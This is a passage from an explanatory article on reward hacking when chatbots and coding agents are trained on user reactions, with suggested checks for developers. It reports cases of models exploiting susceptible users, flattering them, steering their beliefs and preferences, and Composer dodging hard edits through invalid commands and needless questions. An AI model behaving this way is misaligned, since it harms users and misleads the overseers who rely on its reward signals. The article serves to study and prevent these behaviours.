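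- **Using public tests:** Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found little change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.
- **Reading the chatbot's reasoning:** When asked to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

These results depend on user reactions that the researchers designed, and the researchers acknowledge that the setting with harmful activities was unrealistic. Testing on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a susceptible minority, but they don't show how many real users would reward such treatment.

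Users' votes may reward harmful responses unless the users notice the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to assess more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations that the model flagged because they might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. It was also higher in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that they often regretted, such as sending a message it had written.

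Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. They also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers had little effect on the rate of harmful ones. The bias in raw votes may therefore be weaker in a reward model trained on broader data, but this one didn't protect users either.

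El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases. The share of the Qwen model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, although the Llama model's fell. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the share of its pitches with false claims had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims can't explain most of that advantage.

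None of these studies trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and then checked whether it treated susceptible people differently. The finding that a model will target 2% of users still comes only from simulations.

### A coding agent that avoided difficult work

Cursor found reward hacking in a system that was learning from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

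Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, such as broken requests to read a file, so Composer began to issue such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. As a hypothetical example, if a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and the chance of success is 30%, attempting the edit scores −0.4 on average. Asking a question instead scores 0, even if the user's instructions were clear. Cursor noticed that the proportion of responses with edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

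Jackson and colleagues argue that users are more likely to catch reward hacking when they are trying to get real work done. That is plausible for Composer, since programmers notice missing code and a simple count can show that edits are disappearing. The argument is weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy. Models can also learn to ask the wrong number of questions. Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few, and Composer learned to ask too many. Because the right number depends on the task, counting questions can show that something has changed but not whether the change is bad.

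### When the model changes the user

A model can also raise its reward by changing what users want. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the total after n conspiracy theories is

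−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The system therefore gains from the third one onwards. Once Bob has changed, his reactions are sincere and he would also give the system five stars, so comparing his behaviour with his ratings would reveal nothing wrong.

Training the system to consider only the next one or two reactions would remove this incentive, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon discourages clickbait but rewards changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences the system should satisfy, and found problems with all of them.

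| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | It can ignore any earlier objections |
| The user's at the start | It may stop the user from changing their mind |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | It can't help the user to develop better ones |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do very little |
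| The user's now, ignoring the future | It still favours clickbait |
| Those that developers consider best | Someone has to decide which those are |
| All the user's possible preferences, with none worse served than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Some influence is welcome. If an app persuades someone who hates running to try it, and they come to love it, the scores could look just like Bob's. Developers can't distinguish the two cases from a log of reactions, so they have to decide which changes are acceptable.

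Some evidence suggests that chatbots affect how people feel about other parts of their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The difference is small, but a developer who looked only at reactions to the chatbot would miss it.

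Changes in users' expressed mood can also be misleading. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn et al., 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot, using simulated users based on real conversations. Rewarding agreement and other friendly reactions raised the predicted chance that users would return, and users expressed less distress. But users also wrote shorter messages, so the researchers concluded that they were revealing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages instead led users to express more distress and dwell on their problems. A reward that combined 26 signals avoided both effects in simulation, and a model trained with it improved retention in a live A/B test.

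Users may also change what they ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a hypothetical example in which two models write usable routine emails 90% of the time. One writes excellent emails more often, so users start trusting it with difficult ones. It succeeds at 70% of these, compared with 30% for the other model. But it gets so many more of them that its overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker model. An A/B test based on success would favour the weaker model, and training on success could teach a model to steer people towards easy requests. Giving both models the same requests would show which is better, and comparing the requests each receives in use would show whether users have changed what they ask for.

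### Checks before and after release

The first check is to train versions with several different weights on the signal and read their answers to the same prompts. The version with the highest weight is useful even if it will never be released, because it exaggerates whatever the signal encourages. Meta's goodbyes were obvious at a weight of 0.3, and counting them would then have revealed them at 0.1 too. Reading the answers also catches failures that a score can miss. One training method that Zhu and colleagues tried gave high predicted retention, but the chatbot's messages had collapsed into a repeated filler word.

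Developers should keep an explicit rating out of training so that it remains an independent check. Some of the ratings should come from experts, since users often rate flattery highly. Developers also shouldn't use these ratings to choose among dozens of model versions, because the winner may have scored highest partly by suiting the raters' biases.

Developers should then look at small groups of users separately. If a new version makes 2% of users rate it a full point lower, the overall average falls by only 0.02. Users who have been manipulated may give higher ratings, so developers also need to read conversations. Small random samples can easily miss rare problems. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of containing none. A language model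 can select suspicious conversations for people to read, though it may miss subtle manipulation. Developers can also send the same request with different descriptions of the user and compare the responses. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot's advice changed when they altered only the user's character.

Developers can use these checks to cap the signal's weight. A reasonable limit is the highest weight that doesn't lower the independent ratings or cause harm in any group. Meta's weight of 0.1 may not suit other systems, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the other rewards. A safer option is to use the signal only to rank candidates, as *CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta doing after version 12 failed. Zhu and colleagues found that the combined reward worked well for choosing among candidates, but full reinforcement learning on it lengthened the chatbot's replies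 from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance.

Finally, developers need a rule for rolling back an update, and they should agree on the measures, limits and person responsible before release. They should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with the latest. If every release is 0.5% worse than the last, each change may be too small to notice, but after 30 releases the system will be about 14% worse. The version they roll back to also has to pass the same tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced its flattering update with the March version, which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also counted as too sycophantic.
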